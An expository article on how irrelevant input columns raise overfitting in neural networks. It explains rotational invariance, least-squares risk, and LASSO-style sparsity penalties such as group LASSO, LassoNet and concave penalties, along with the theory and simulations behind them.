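# Dropout, Recurrent Dropout and LASSO as Defences Against Noisy High-Dimensional Inputs in Neural Networks

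## Why do uninformative inputs hurt a neural network?

A neural network is a function that turns a list of input variables into a prediction using adjustable numbers called weights. Many practical problems have hundreds or thousands of input variables, but only a few carry information about the target, the quantity to predict. For example, a medical study might record the activity of 20,000 genes in 200 patients, with perhaps a dozen of those genes related to the disease. An input is uninformative if it adds nothing to what the informative inputs already reveal about the target. In practice, uninformative inputs make overfitting worse, even though the network could in principle give them zero weight. The network fits chance patterns in the training sample, which makes its predictions on new data less accurate.

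Dropout, recurrent dropout and LASSO are regularisers, which are additions to training meant to reduce overfitting. Dropout sets randomly chosen units of the network to zero during training. Recurrent dropout does the same in networks that process sequences, acting on the connections or states that carry memory from one time step to the next. LASSO, an older method from statistics, penalises the absolute size of the weights, which pushes some of them to exactly zero. Practitioners often recommend these methods against noisy high-dimensional inputs, and some researchers also defend dropout as approximate Bayesian inference. Whether any of them helps depends on how uninformative inputs affect a network.

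### Input columns and first-layer weights

In a feedforward network, numbers pass from input to output through successive layers without looping back. Each unit in the first layer multiplies every input by a separate weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function. A table of 1,000 columns feeding 256 such units needs 256,000 first-layer weights. If only ten columns matter, the 253,440 weights on the other 990 columns should be zero, but training starts them at small random values.

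Training usually uses gradient descent, which moves all the weights a small step in the direction that reduces the training error. Backpropagation finds that direction by computing, layer by layer, how the error changes with each weight. For a first-layer unit, each step is a combination of the training input vectors, a fact used in *A case where a spindly two-layer linear network whips any neural network* (Warmuth, Kotłowski and Amid, 2020). With fewer examples than inputs, some directions in input space are at right angles to every training example. Plain gradient descent leaves the random starting weights unchanged along those directions, and new data will generally have components there. With more examples than inputs, descent can reach every direction, but in a finite sample an irrelevant input still correlates slightly with the target by chance, and descent lowers the training error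 by giving it weight.

The two standard penalties act on this directly. Instead of minimising the training error alone, the modeller minimises

training error + λ · R(w),

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The L2 penalty, known as ridge in regression and weight decay in networks, takes R(w) to be the sum of squared weights. The L1 penalty, which is the LASSO penalty, takes the sum of absolute weights. The pull of L2 on a weight is proportional to the weight itself, so it fades as the weight shrinks, and small weights stay small without vanishing. The pull of L1 keeps its full strength all the way down, which is how it produces exact zeros.

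### Three kinds of input noise

People use "noisy inputs" to mean three different problems, and a method that helps with one can be useless or harmful for another. As an example, a power company might predict tomorrow's electricity demand from a table with one row per day.

Some input columns are irrelevant, such as a meter's serial number or the rainfall on another continent. Adding them does not change the accuracy of the best possible predictor. They hurt only because the network has to estimate their weights from limited data, and for a fixed number of columns this harm shrinks as the number of examples n grows.

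Measurement error, by contrast, affects columns that do matter. If the thermometer is a degree or two off each day, even the best possible predictor becomes less accurate, and more data cannot fix that. Suppose demand depends linearly on temperature, the true temperature has variance v, and the thermometer adds independent error of variance u. The best weight on the reading is then v/(v + u) times the best weight on the true temperature. The network should therefore shrink the weight, but not to zero, because that would discard the signal.

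Inputs can also disappear or become corrupted after training. For example, a thermometer might fail, so that the data feed delivers zeros. The training error doesn't reflect this risk because the training data were clean, and the damage depends on how heavily the predictions rely on that column. A second thermometer beside the first would be redundant during training but would help if the first failed. A method that prunes redundant columns can therefore make the network more vulnerable to such failures.

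The exact results in the rest of the theory below concern irrelevant columns alone.

### The cost in least squares

Least squares, the standard way to fit a linear model, shows the price of irrelevant columns without any approximation. Suppose the target is a weighted sum of d Gaussian inputs plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, and only s of the true weights differ from zero. Least squares chooses the weights with the smallest squared error on the n training examples. Its excess risk is its expected squared prediction error on new data above that of the best possible predictor. Whenever n > d + 1, this equals

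σ²d / (n − d − 1).

Breiman and Freedman worked out this case in 1983, and *Teacher Supervision, Fixed Representations and Calibration* (2026) gives a short derivation. If the inputs are held fixed as an n × d matrix X, the fitted weights differ from the true ones by a Gaussian error with covariance σ²(XᵀX)⁻¹. Over random draws of the inputs, (XᵀX)⁻¹ has mean Σ⁻¹/(n − d − 1), where Σ is the covariance of the inputs. Excess risk weights the errors by Σ, which cancels Σ⁻¹, so each of the d columns adds σ²/(n − d − 1) to the expected excess risk.

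The formula does not include s. Least squares has to estimate a weight for every column, so an irrelevant column adds as much excess risk as an informative one. With 100 examples, the excess risk is about 0.11σ² at 10 columns, 1.02σ² at 50 and 10σ² at 90. Each further column adds more than the one before, from about 0.013σ² for the eleventh to about 1.4σ² for the ninety-first. If five columns were informative and we knew which ones, least squares on those five alone would have an excess risk of 0.053σ², nearly 190 times less than on all 90.

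The Gaussian assumption does not exaggerate the problem. *Exact minimax risk for linear least squares* (Mourtada, 2019) proves that the worst-case excess risk is at least σ²d/(n − d + 1) for every distribution of the inputs. This bound is 8.2σ² at 90 columns, so Gaussian inputs are close to the easiest case. The paper also proves that no method has a smaller worst-case excess risk than least squares when the true relation is linear, its weights can take any values, and the input distribution is not degenerate. To do better, a method has to assume something about the weights. When most columns are irrelevant, the obvious assumption is sparsity, which means that most of the weights are zero.

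Networks often have more inputs than examples (d > n), and infinitely many weight vectors then fit the training data perfectly. *Two models of double descent for weak features* (Belkin, Hsu and Xu, 2019) computes the risk of the one with the smallest sum of squares. This risk is infinite when d is within one of n and comes down again beyond that, which gave "double descent" its name. The second descent helps less than it seems to when only a few inputs carry the signal. With 100 examples and 1,000 standard Gaussian inputs, the noise term is back to 0.11σ², the same as with 10 inputs. But the excess risk now has a second term, (1 − n/d) times the sum of the squared true weights, which here is 90 per cent of the signal's variance, compared with 100 per cent for predicting the average every time.

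### Rotational invariance

A network trained by gradient descent may also fail to find the useful columns, even though it isn't restricted to linear models as least squares is. Ng (2004) gave a general reason for this doubt, based on a symmetry, in *Feature selection, L1 vs. L2 regularization, and rotational invariance*.

Take a training set S and a rotation M of the d-dimensional input space. Write MS for the same training set with every input vector x replaced by Mx and every label left alone. Write L[S](x) for the prediction that a learning method L makes at x after training on S. The method is rotationally invariant if

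L[S](x) = L[MS](Mx)

for every training set, rotation and test point. For a method that uses random numbers, the two predictions only have to follow the same distribution.

A rotation replaces the table's columns with weighted sums of them. Turning two columns by 45 degrees gives (x₁ − x₂)/√2 and (x₁ + x₂)/√2, so a target that depended on x₁ alone now depends equally on both new columns. Rotating a thousand columns can turn a problem with one informative input into one where every input matters a little. A rotationally invariant method does exactly as well on the rotated table as on the original, so it gains nothing from the signal being in a single column.

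Logistic regression, which passes one weighted sum through an S-shaped curve to produce a probability, is rotationally invariant under an L2 penalty. Ng proves this by showing that rotating the weights along with the inputs changes neither the weighted sums nor the sum of squared weights, so the best weights for the rotated table are the rotated best weights. An L1 penalty breaks this invariance because rotation can change the sum of absolute weights. For example, rotating the weight vector (1, 0) by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71), which raises the sum from 1 to 1.41. For weight vectors of the same length, L1 therefore penalises weight on a single column less than weight spread across several, while L2 penalises both equally.

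Ng listed networks trained by backpropagation among the invariant methods without giving a proof. He attached a condition: the initial weights must come from a spherically symmetric distribution, for instance independent Gaussians of equal variance. Warmuth and colleagues supplied the proof in their 2020 paper, by induction on the training steps:

1. Rotate the training inputs and the initial first-layer weights together. Every weighted sum entering the first layer stays the same.
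2. The rest of the network depends on the inputs only through those sums, so its outputs, its errors and the updates to its later layers stay the same.
3. The gradient for a first-layer unit is the input vector times an error signal. The error signal has not changed and the input vector has rotated, so the update rotates as well.
4. After the update, the first-layer weights are still the rotated copy of what they would have been, and the argument repeats for the next step.

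Because the initial distribution is the same in every direction, the rotated starting point is as likely as the original one. The argument holds for any depth, width and nonlinear function, as long as the first layer is fully connected, meaning that every unit receives every input.

Ng's other examples of invariant methods include the perceptron and support vector machines with the usual kernels. His examples of methods that are not invariant include L1-penalised logistic regression, naive Bayes, and decision trees that split on one column at a time.

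### The lower bound

Ng proved that for any rotationally invariant method, any error rate ε below 1/8 and any failure probability δ below 1/100, there is a problem with d inputs on which the method needs at least a constant times d/ε training examples to reach error ε with probability at least 1 − δ. In this problem, the label is 1 when the first input reaches some threshold and 0 otherwise, with no label noise. The number of examples needed therefore grows at least linearly with d, even though only one input matters. A good feature-selection method needs only about log d examples for a rule of this kind.

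The proof starts with the family of flat boundaries that cut d-dimensional space in two. This family has a Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension of d + 1, the largest number of points it can label in every possible way. Classical learning theory then implies that, for any method, some input distribution and some flat boundary take on the order of d/ε examples to learn. That boundary generally depends on all the inputs. Ng rotated the space so that the direction perpendicular to the boundary lay along the first axis. The label then depends only on the first input, but the rotated problem is exactly as hard as the original for a rotation-invariant method.

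Warmuth, Kotłowski and Amid built an example that makes the failure easier to picture. Their inputs are the d rows of a Hadamard matrix, a square table of +1s and −1s whose rows are all at right angles to one another, with each row's signs flipped at random. The target is one of the columns. A rotation-invariant method would do equally well on a rotated version in which each example has a single nonzero entry, in a different position from every other example's. In that version, the examples seen so far give no information about the label of an unseen one, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The best prediction is zero, which has a squared error of 1. After training on n of the d examples, the average squared error over all d is therefore at least 1 − n/d, which is still one half when the method has seen half the examples.

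### The upper bound for L1

Ng's paper also shows that the L1 penalty avoids this problem, at least for logistic regression. He assumed that inputs lie between −1 and 1 and that some weight vector with only s nonzero entries, none larger than K in absolute value, predicts well. His procedure holds out part of the data, fits the model to the rest with the sum of absolute weights capped at 0, 1, 2, 4 and so on up to a maximum C, which must be at least sK, and keeps the fit that does best on the held-out part. (Capping the sum is equivalent to penalizing it with a suitable λ.) Error is measured by log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the true label. A number of examples proportional to log d times a polynomial in s, K, C, 1/ε and the logarithm of one over the failure probability is enough to come within ε of the sparse vector's error with high probability.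 If the other quantities are fixed, going from a thousand columns to a million only doubles this number.

The proof bounds the number of distinct predictors that satisfy the cap. If the sum of absolute weights is at most B, and two linear functions count as the same when they agree to within ε, on average, on the training inputs, then the logarithm of the number of distinct functions is at most about (B²/ε²) · log(2d + 1). This is small enough that, with a modest sample, the training loss is close to the true loss for all of them at once, so the one with the lowest training loss has nearly the lowest true loss. Some cap on the list falls between sK and 2sK, which is loose enough to admit the good sparse vector, and choosing the cap on held-out data performs nearly as well as using this one.

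Because the cap is on absolute weights (L1), the size of a prediction cannot exceed B times the largest single input, and adding more columns between −1 and 1 does not raise that maximum. Under an L2 cap, the limit depends on the Euclidean length of the whole input vector, which grows like √d as columns are added. Ng used the same observation to explain how support vector machines can do well in very high dimensions and still suffer from irrelevant features. Their guarantees depend on the gap between the classes relative to the diameter of the data, and irrelevant columns increase the diameter without widening the gap.

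### The simulation

Ng then compared L1- and L2-penalised logistic regression on artificial data. The inputs were Gaussian, and the labels came from a logistic model with a weight of 10 on one input and zero on all the others. Each method had 100 training examples and used 30 per cent of them to choose the penalty strength. Ng increased the total number of inputs to 1,000 and averaged each result over at least 100 trials. With L1, the error hardly changed as inputs were added and was still very low at 1,000, while with L2 it climbed quickly towards 0.5, the error rate of random guessing.

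He repeated the comparison with three equally relevant inputs, and with a third design in which every input carried some information but each weight was half the one before. He scaled the weights to keep the best achievable error the same. L1 clearly outperformed L2 in both designs as the number of inputs grew, and did so again with 200 examples and with log loss as the measure. Choosing the penalty strength on the test data made little difference, so poor tuning does not explain the failure of L2. The simulation contains no neural network, so it is relevant to networks only because of the shared symmetry.

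### How far the theorems reach

The lower bound is a worst-case result, showing that each method has at least one hard problem, which may differ from method to method. *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?* (Li, Zhang and Arora, 2020) points out that Ng's proof therefore leaves open whether a task that is hard for a network under one training procedure could be easy under another. The proof also doesn't show whether a particular dataset with a particular input distribution is hard to learn.

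Later work has closed much of this gap. *Noise misleads rotation invariant algorithms on sparse targets* (Warmuth, Kotłowski and colleagues, 2024) analyses a problem fixed in advance, in which the target is the first input plus Gaussian noise and there are more examples than inputs. Since a rotation-invariant method does equally well on every rotation of a problem, its error cannot be lower than the best achievable average over all rotations. For inputs with no preferred direction, this gives an excess risk of at least about σ²d/n when n is much larger than d, which is again the least-squares rate. Simple methods that are not rotation invariant achieve an excess risk of order σ² log d/n. One of them writes each weight as a product of two parameters and stops gradient descent early. Each weight then changes at a speed proportional to its size, so the weight on the informative input grows large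 while the others are still close to zero.

Ghosh, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Hard labels sampled from sparse targets mislead rotation invariant algorithms*, extended the result to classification with Gaussian inputs and a sparse logistic target. Measured in log loss, every rotationally invariant method has an excess risk of order (d − 1)/n, against a stated s log d/n for the product form. The lower bound is the firmer result, because the theorem for the product form also includes a term that does not shrink with n. The problem also occurs with nonlinear targets. *SGD Finds then Tunes Features in Two-Layer Neural Networks* (2023) proves that when the label depends on whether two of d binary inputs agree, any rotationally invariant method has an error of at least 3 per cent with up to d/log²d examples.

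These fixed-problem bounds require inputs that are distributed the same way in every direction, which is rarely true of real tables. Warmuth and colleagues gave a counterexample in which the scale of the informative column is doubled. An invariant method that uses the direction of greatest variance as its weight vector then finds the signal at once. Invariant methods cannot exploit the column boundaries, but they can still exploit the shape of the data, so irrelevant columns with little variance may do little harm. Experiments are needed to measure how much of the handicap remains on real data. In one test by the same group, on images of clothing, doubling the number of inputs by adding noise pixels cut a fully connected network's accuracy from 85 to 71 per cent.

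The upper bound applies to fewer models than the lower bound. Ng proved it for logistic regression and noted that it extends to related models such as linear least squares. Fitting these models under an L1 cap is a convex problem, so any local optimum is global, and the proof relies on reaching that optimum. The training error of a multilayer network is not convex, so the theorem gives no guarantee for an L1 penalty on a network's first layer.

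The optimiser also matters. Few people now train networks with plain gradient descent. Adam, a very common choice, divides each weight's step by a running estimate of the size of that weight's own gradient. This division works one coordinate at a time, and Li and colleagues list Adam and the related AdaGrad among the methods that break rotational invariance. In *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, Singh (2026) classified a wider set of optimisers by a closely related symmetry. He studied rotations inside models built as a product of two matrices, not rotations of the inputs, but the algebraic condition on the update is the same for a first-layer weight matrix, so his classification should carry over.

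| Part of training | Compatible with rotational invariance | Breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Optimiser | Gradient descent, momentum, Muon, Shampoo | Adam, AdaGrad, RMSProp, Lion, Adafactor |
| Initial first-layer weights | Independent Gaussians of equal variance | Distributions that are not spherically symmetric |
| Penalty | L2 | L1 |

Ng's lower bound therefore doesn't apply to a network trained with Adam, but uninformative inputs may still hurt such a network. Adam's performance depends on the original coordinates. *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (2024) reports that randomly rotating all the weights made training worse in every setting tried. Even a small rotation of the data can remove Adam's advantage over gradient descent. In *How do simple rotations affect the implicit bias of Adam?*, DePavia, Charisopoulos and Willett (2025) trained two-layer networks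 on a two-dimensional classification problem where Adam finds a curved boundary close to the ideal one and gradient descent finds a straight one. When they rotated the data by less than six degrees, Adam also found a straight boundary, which was worse than gradient descent's.

The little theory available suggests that adaptive optimisers are poorly suited to sparse targets. Warmuth and colleagues derived the exact training path of AdaGrad for a noisy linear problem with one informative input, and found that it bends away from the sparse solution. Adam showed the same bias. Scaling each weight's step by its own gradient gives the irrelevant columns, whose gradients are small, nearly the same speed as the informative one, so these optimisers fit the noise before the signal. The 2024 paper leaves open whether this carries over from linear models to networks with hidden layers.

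## How does LASSO remove inputs from a network?

Training alone does little to stop a network from using uninformative inputs, so a modeller who expects most inputs to be irrelevant needs a penalty that favours using few of them. Robert Tibshirani introduced LASSO in 1996 to do this for linear models, where removing an input means setting one weight to zero. In a network, each input has many outgoing weights, and removing the input means setting all of them to zero. Most work on LASSO for networks deals with this difference.

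### Soft thresholding

For a linear model, LASSO chooses the weights that minimise

(1/2n) Σᵢ (yᵢ − w·xᵢ)² + λ Σⱼ |wⱼ|,

where xᵢ is the i-th training example, yᵢ is its target and wⱼ is the weight on input j. The solution has a simple formula when the columns are at right angles to one another and each has a mean square of 1. The problem then splits into a separate one for each column, which is to minimise ½(zⱼ − wⱼ)² + λ|wⱼ|, where zⱼ is the least-squares weight. The answer is

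wⱼ = sign(zⱼ) · max(|zⱼ| − λ, 0).

This rule, known as soft thresholding, moves each weight towards zero by λ, or to exactly zero if its magnitude is less than λ. With λ = 0.1, least-squares weights of 0.5, −0.3 and 0.08 become 0.4, −0.2 and 0.

The least-squares weight of an irrelevant column is pure noise with standard deviation σ/√n. With d columns, the chance that its absolute value exceeds σ√(2 ln d / n) is less than 1/d, so a λ near this threshold removes nearly all such columns. On average, 0.2 out of 1,000 noise weights exceed this threshold, and 0.15 out of a million. The threshold rises slowly with the number of columns, and for the same n it is only 1.41 times as high for a million columns as for a thousand.

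LASSO also shrinks the weights of the informative columns by λ, so each one adds about σ²(1 + 2 ln d)/n to the excess risk, compared with σ²/n per column for least squares. With d = 1,000 columns, that is 14.8 times as much, but the irrelevant columns add almost nothing. If five columns are informative, the total excess risk is about 74σ²/n, compared with 1,000σ²/n for least squares on all the columns.

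### Where LASSO fails in linear models

When inputs are correlated, as they are in real data, LASSO can select an irrelevant one however much data it has. Suppose the target is x₁ + x₂ plus noise, where x₁ and x₂ are independent, and a third column equals 0.6x₁ + 0.6x₂ plus separate noise. Putting a small weight δ on the third column and taking 0.6δ off each of the other two lowers the penalty by λ(1.2δ − δ) = 0.2λδ, but raises the squared error only in proportion to δ². For a small enough δ, the penalty falls by more than the error rises, so the LASSO solution always includes the third column. Statisticians rule out such cases with the "irrepresentable condition", which limits how well the informative columns can predict any irrelevant one.

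Shrinkage can make LASSO select irrelevant columns even when the columns are independent. As λ falls from a high value, columns enter the model one after another. Su, Bogdan and Candès (2015) proved in *False Discoveries Occur Early on the Lasso Path* that when a fixed share of the columns is informative, some irrelevant columns enter before the last informative one, no matter how strong the true effects are. The shrunken weights leave part of the signal unexplained. This remainder acts as extra noise, and some irrelevant columns correlate with it by chance.

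Cross-validation, the usual way of choosing λ, makes this worse. It repeatedly holds out part of the data and picks the λ that best predicts the held-out part. A small λ shrinks the true effects less, so the λ that predicts best is usually too small to exclude all the noise.

### Groups of weights

The obvious way to apply LASSO to a network is to put an L1 penalty on every weight. This sets many weights to zero, but it removes an input only if all of that input's first-layer weights are zero. The network from the previous section has 990 irrelevant inputs and 256 first-layer units. If the penalty set each first-layer weight on an irrelevant input to zero with probability 0.99, independently of the others, all 256 of an input's weights would be zero with probability 0.99²⁵⁶, or about 0.08. The network would still use more than 900 of the irrelevant inputs, even though 99 per cent of their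 weights were zero.

Group LASSO avoids this by treating the outgoing weights of input j as one vector wⱼ and penalising its length:

λ Σⱼ ‖wⱼ‖, where ‖wⱼ‖ = √(sum of the squared weights in wⱼ).

Unlike an L2 penalty, this penalty does not square the vector's length. It therefore pulls on the group with the same strength however short the vector is, as L1 does on a single weight, so the whole vector can reach zero. Like L1, it also breaks rotational invariance, because rotating the inputs mixes the groups.

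Feng and Simon (2017), in *Sparse-Input Neural Networks for High-dimensional Nonparametric Regression and Classification*, combined the L1 and group penalties. The penalty for each input is (1 − α) times the sum of its absolute weights plus α times the length of its weight vector. The group part removes inputs, and the L1 part thins out the connections of the inputs that remain. In a simulation with 250 examples and 50 inputs, six of them informative, emphasising the group part rather than the L1 part left a smaller share of the weight on irrelevant inputs, but the prediction error barely changed (0.009 against 0.010).

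### The proximal step

The length of wⱼ has no gradient at zero, which is exactly where the irrelevant inputs should end up. Proximal gradient descent therefore treats the training error and the penalty separately. It first takes an ordinary gradient step of size η on the training error, and then applies

wⱼ ← max(0, 1 − ηλ/‖wⱼ‖) · wⱼ

to every input. This is soft thresholding for a vector: it shortens wⱼ by ηλ and keeps its direction.

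For example, let η = 0.1 and λ = 0.5, so ηλ = 0.05. An input with outgoing weights (0.3, 0.4) has length 0.5, and the step multiplies both weights by 0.9 to give (0.27, 0.36). An input with weights (0.03, −0.02) has length 0.036, which is less than 0.05, so both weights become exactly zero. The next gradient step may move them away from zero, but the proximal step returns them to zero unless the gradient of the training error with respect to these weights is longer than λ. The input therefore stays out of the network until using it would reduce the training error faster than it increases the penalty.

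Many people add the penalty to the loss and run plain gradient descent. The penalty's gradient always has length λ, so each step moves the weight vector by 0.05, even when the vector is only 0.036 long. It overshoots zero by 0.014, comes back on the next step and keeps oscillating. The weights get small, but they don't become zero unless someone afterwards sets weights below an arbitrary threshold to zero.

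In *Sparsely Grouped Input Variables for Neural Networks*, Li, Nuechterlein and colleagues (2019) trained a network to recognise splice sites, the places where cells cut RNA, from seven neighbouring nucleotides, each represented by a group of four input columns. With the group penalty and stochastic gradient descent, the network never dropped a nucleotide. They then used an algorithm that goes through the groups in turn, measures how much the loss rises without each one, and permanently removes a group when the average rise is below λ. The number of nucleotides it removed depended on λ. Removing one lowered the correlation between predictions and truth from 0.67 to 0.64, and removing three lowered it to 0.54.

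### The scaling loophole

A penalty on the first layer alone has another weakness in the many networks that use the ReLU function, which returns its input if positive and zero otherwise. Dividing a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias by 100 divides its output by 100, and multiplying its outgoing weights by 100 cancels the change. Doing this to every unit in the first layer leaves the network's predictions unchanged but cuts the penalty by 99 per cent. Because this rescaling has no limit, the penalised problem has no minimum, and the penalty need not remove any of the network's inputs.

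Units based on tanh, an S-shaped function that levels off at −1 and 1, only partly close the loophole. They are nearly linear for small inputs, so rescaling still works for any part of the prediction that doesn't depend on their curvature.

The most common fix is an L2 penalty on the later layers, which discourages large weights there. Feng and Simon used one, and *Sparse-Input Neural Network using Group Concave Regularization* (Luo and Halabi, 2023) applied one to all the weights. The two penalties then act together. In a ReLU network with one hidden layer, the lowest total penalty that rescaling can reach is proportional to λ^(2/3) · λ₀^(1/3), where λ₀ is the strength of the L2 penalty. Cutting λ₀ by a factor of 1,000 therefore makes the combined penalty ten times weaker, so a λ chosen with one value of λ₀ doesn't carry over to another. Feng and Simon usually fixed λ₀ at 0.001 or less and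 then tuned λ.

In *Validation-Free Sparse Learning*, Van Cutsem, Sardy and Ma (2025) prevent later layers from compensating for small first-layer weights by scaling up. They fix the length of the incoming weight vector at 1 for every unit after the first layer.

### LassoNet

Lemhadri, Ruan and colleagues (2019), in *LassoNet*, took a different route and attached the decision about each input to a single number. Their network adds a linear model to an ordinary feedforward network g, so that the prediction is θ·x + g(x). The linear part is a skip connection, which carries the inputs straight to the output. Training minimises

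training error + λ Σⱼ |θⱼ|, subject to |wⱼₖ| ≤ M|θⱼ| for every first-layer unit k,

where wⱼₖ is the weight from input j to unit k. If θⱼ is zero, all the outgoing weights of input j must be zero too. Setting M = 0 switches off the hidden units and leaves ordinary LASSO, while a very large M gives a standard network with no penalty. The default is M = 10.

It may seem that this design would discard an input whose effect is purely nonlinear, such as x², because the best linear weight for it is zero. The proximal step shows why it need not. For each input, the step finds the closest θⱼ and wⱼ that satisfy the constraint, after charging ηλ for each unit of |θⱼ|. Working through the formula, it removes an input only when

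|θⱼ| + M Σₖ |wⱼₖ| ≤ ηλ.

If M = 10, ηλ = 0.05 and two inputs both have θⱼ = 0.01, their hidden weights determine whether each is removed. The first input has hidden weights of 0.002 and 0.001, so the left side is 0.04, which is below ηλ, and the input is removed. The second has hidden weights of 0.3 and 0.2, so the left side is 5.01 and the input stays. The step also raises its θⱼ to 0.029 to allow for the larger hidden weight. The sum includes all the first-layer units, so a wide layer needs a larger λ to remove the same noise.

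The order in which λ values are tried also matters. Lemhadri and colleagues first trained the full network without a penalty, then raised λ in small steps, starting each fit from the previous one. Starting from an empty network and lowering λ, as is usual for linear LASSO, led to solutions that predicted worse. Luo and Halabi found the same with group penalties. When they started from an empty network, the fit stayed at the same sparse model until λ was very small, then jumped to using every input.

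LassoNet does not penalise its later layers, so rescaling the weights could in principle still lower the penalty without changing the network's output. If the network has spare hidden units, training could shrink θ and the first-layer weights together, enlarge the later weights, and use the spare units to reproduce the linear part. Starting from a trained network and changing the weights only slightly at each λ may be what prevents this in practice.

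Lemhadri and colleagues tested LassoNet on the Boston housing data, which has 13 inputs, after adding 13 columns of Gaussian noise. Test error was lowest when LassoNet selected 13 inputs, 12 of which were real. They also compared it with three other selection methods on six datasets, keeping 50 inputs each time and training a new network on them. LassoNet came first or tied for first on all six. But a network with all the inputs was more accurate every time. On spoken letters, which have 617 inputs, its accuracy was 95.3 per cent, compared with 88.5 per cent for LassoNet's 50. The removed inputs were mostly weak or redundant, but they still carried some signal.

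### Guarantees for the global optimum

Theorists have proved that penalties of this kind can identify a network's informative inputs. Almost all of these proofs apply only to the global optimum, the weights with the lowest penalised error, whereas training only finds weights that small steps cannot improve.

Feng and Simon proved such a result for tanh networks. They assumed that the best network uses only s of the d inputs, that the later weights are bounded, and that the expected error curves upwards around the best solution. With the size of the network fixed, and leaving out logarithms that don't involve d, the excess risk is then of order

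s^(5/2) · log d / n,

and the total weight on irrelevant inputs is of order s^(5/2) · √(log d / n). The theorem shows that this weight shrinks as n grows, not that it is ever exactly zero. Feng and Simon say openly that there is a gap between the global optimum in the theorem and their algorithm, which is only sure to reach a point where the slope is zero.

Their simulations test whether the rates still hold for trained networks. The target was a small tanh network with six informative inputs. As n grew from 100 to 3,200, the excess risk fell with a slope of 1.03 on a logarithmic scale, very close to the predicted 1. The slope for the irrelevant weights was 0.58, against a predicted 0.5, but only from 400 examples upwards.

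The evidence on how excess risk grows with the number of inputs, d, is weaker. In a simulation with 200 examples and 25 to 400 inputs, Feng and Simon modelled the excess risk as a combination of d and log d. The coefficients were 0.0003 for d and 0.031 for log d, and they concluded that the risk grows with log d. But over this range the d term adds about 0.11 to the risk and the log d term adds about 0.09, so the simulation doesn't rule out linear growth.

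Li, Wang and Ding (2023), in *Provable Identifiability of Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks via LASSO Regularization*, showed that an ordinary L1 penalty can recover the network itself. In their setting the inputs are Gaussian, and the data come from a network with r ReLU units, output weights of 1 or −1 and only m nonzero first-layer weights. Among all networks of this form that fit the data to within the noise level σ, they take the one with the smallest sum of absolute first-layer weights. With probability at least 1 − δ, its weights differ from the true ones by at most a constant times σ, apart from the order of the units, provided that

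n > c · m³ · r¹³ · log⁴(d/δ)

for some constant c. The noise must be small, below a constant divided by r, and the weight vectors of different units must point in clearly different directions.

The required sample grows slowly with the number of inputs, d, although log⁴ d increases 16-fold from a thousand inputs to a million, while Ng's bound for logistic regression only doubles. The number of units matters far more, since going from two to four multiplies the required sample by 8,192. When there is noise, the theorem also doesn't guarantee that uninformative inputs get weights of exactly zero. To recover the informative inputs, one must discard every input whose weight vector is shorter than a cutoff, and the true weight vectors of the informative inputs must be at least twice as long as that cutoff. Li, Wang and Ding trained a penalised version by stochastic gradient descent, which the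 theorem doesn't cover.

Adaptive group LASSO does identify the exact set of inputs in the limit of unlimited data. It works in two stages. The first fits a network and records the length Lⱼ of each input's weight vector. The second fits again with the penalty

λ Σⱼ ‖wⱼ‖ / Lⱼ^γ, with γ > 0.

If γ is 1, the penalty strength is 2λ for an input with a first-stage length of 0.5 and 100λ for one with a length of 0.01. The penalty therefore removes noise inputs and hardly shrinks strong ones.

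Dinh and Ho (2020), in *Consistent feature selection for neural networks via Adaptive Group Lasso*, proved that the probability of selecting exactly the informative inputs approaches 1 as the amount of data grows, for tanh networks with one hidden layer and one output. Their follow-up, *Consistent Feature Selection for Analytic Deep Neural Networks* (2020), extended this to deep networks with smooth units, using group LASSO as the first stage of Adaptive Group LASSO. It also gives evidence that group LASSO alone may not converge on the right inputs, however much data there is. These theorems too define the fitted network as a global optimum, and they assume that the true relation is exactly a network of the given form.

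### Penalties that fade for large weights

Concave penalties reduce shrinkage in a single stage. Near zero, they pull a weight vector as strongly as LASSO does, but the pull weakens as the vector grows and eventually disappears. Luo and Halabi applied MCP (the minimax concave penalty) and SCAD (smoothly clipped absolute deviation) to the length of each input's weight vector. For MCP with a step size of 1, the proximal step leaves vectors longer than aλ unchanged, where a is a constant above 1. A shorter vector gets the group LASSO step and is then multiplied by a/(a − 1). With λ = 0.1 and a = 3, a vector of length 0.5 stays at 0.5, whereas group LASSO would cut it to 0.4. A vector of length 0.05 becomes zero under both.

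In their main simulation, Luo and Halabi used 1,000 inputs and 500 examples, and repeated the experiment 200 times. The target was a nonlinear function of four of the inputs, with an interaction, a logarithm and an exponential. Group LASSO kept 245 inputs on average and still missed 29 per cent of the informative ones, while group MCP kept 4.1 and missed 6 per cent. With only 20 inputs, more data did not make group LASSO more selective. It kept an average of 17.7 inputs with 300 examples and 19.3 with 500.

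This failure comes partly from tuning. Luo and Halabi chose λ by prediction error on held-out data, which favours a small λ when the penalty shrinks the true effects. A concave penalty allows a larger λ because it shrinks the weights on strong inputs little or not at all.

### Setting λ from pure noise

Van Cutsem and colleagues dropped validation data altogether and asked how large λ must be to reject every input when none of them matters. For any dataset, they derived the smallest λ at which a first layer of zeros is a local minimum of the penalised error. In a ReLU network with one hidden layer it is

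max over j of |Σᵢ xᵢⱼ(yᵢ − ȳ)| / √(Σᵢ (yᵢ − ȳ)²),

where ȳ is the average target. They then replaced the targets with simulated noise many times, computed this number each time and set λ to the value that 95 per cent of the results fall below. The noise level cancels in the ratio, so nobody has to know σ. For 50 independent columns with a standard deviation of 1, the method gives a λ of about 3.3. The calculation is the network version of the σ√(2 ln d / n) rule, since both are based on the largest of d chance correlations.

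This penalty is also concave. Each first-layer weight w contributes |w|/(1 + |w|^0.9), which is nearly the same for all large weights. Training raises the penalty strength λ and the concavity in stages, switches to proximal steps to obtain exact zeros, and then refits the remaining network without a penalty.

Van Cutsem and colleagues judged methods by exact support recovery, the share of runs in which a method selects all the informative inputs and no others. In a linear test with 70 examples, 250 inputs and up to 25 informative ones, methods that set λ from pure noise recovered the exact set almost every time when few inputs were informative, then failed abruptly as that number grew. Methods that used cross-validation showed no such sharp change and recovered the exact set less often at every number of informative inputs. In a nonlinear test with 500 examples, 50 inputs and up to 20 informative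 ones, the target was a sum of terms of the form 10|x₂ − x₁|. The concave penalty with λ set from noise again did best, ahead of LassoNet and two methods based on decision trees.

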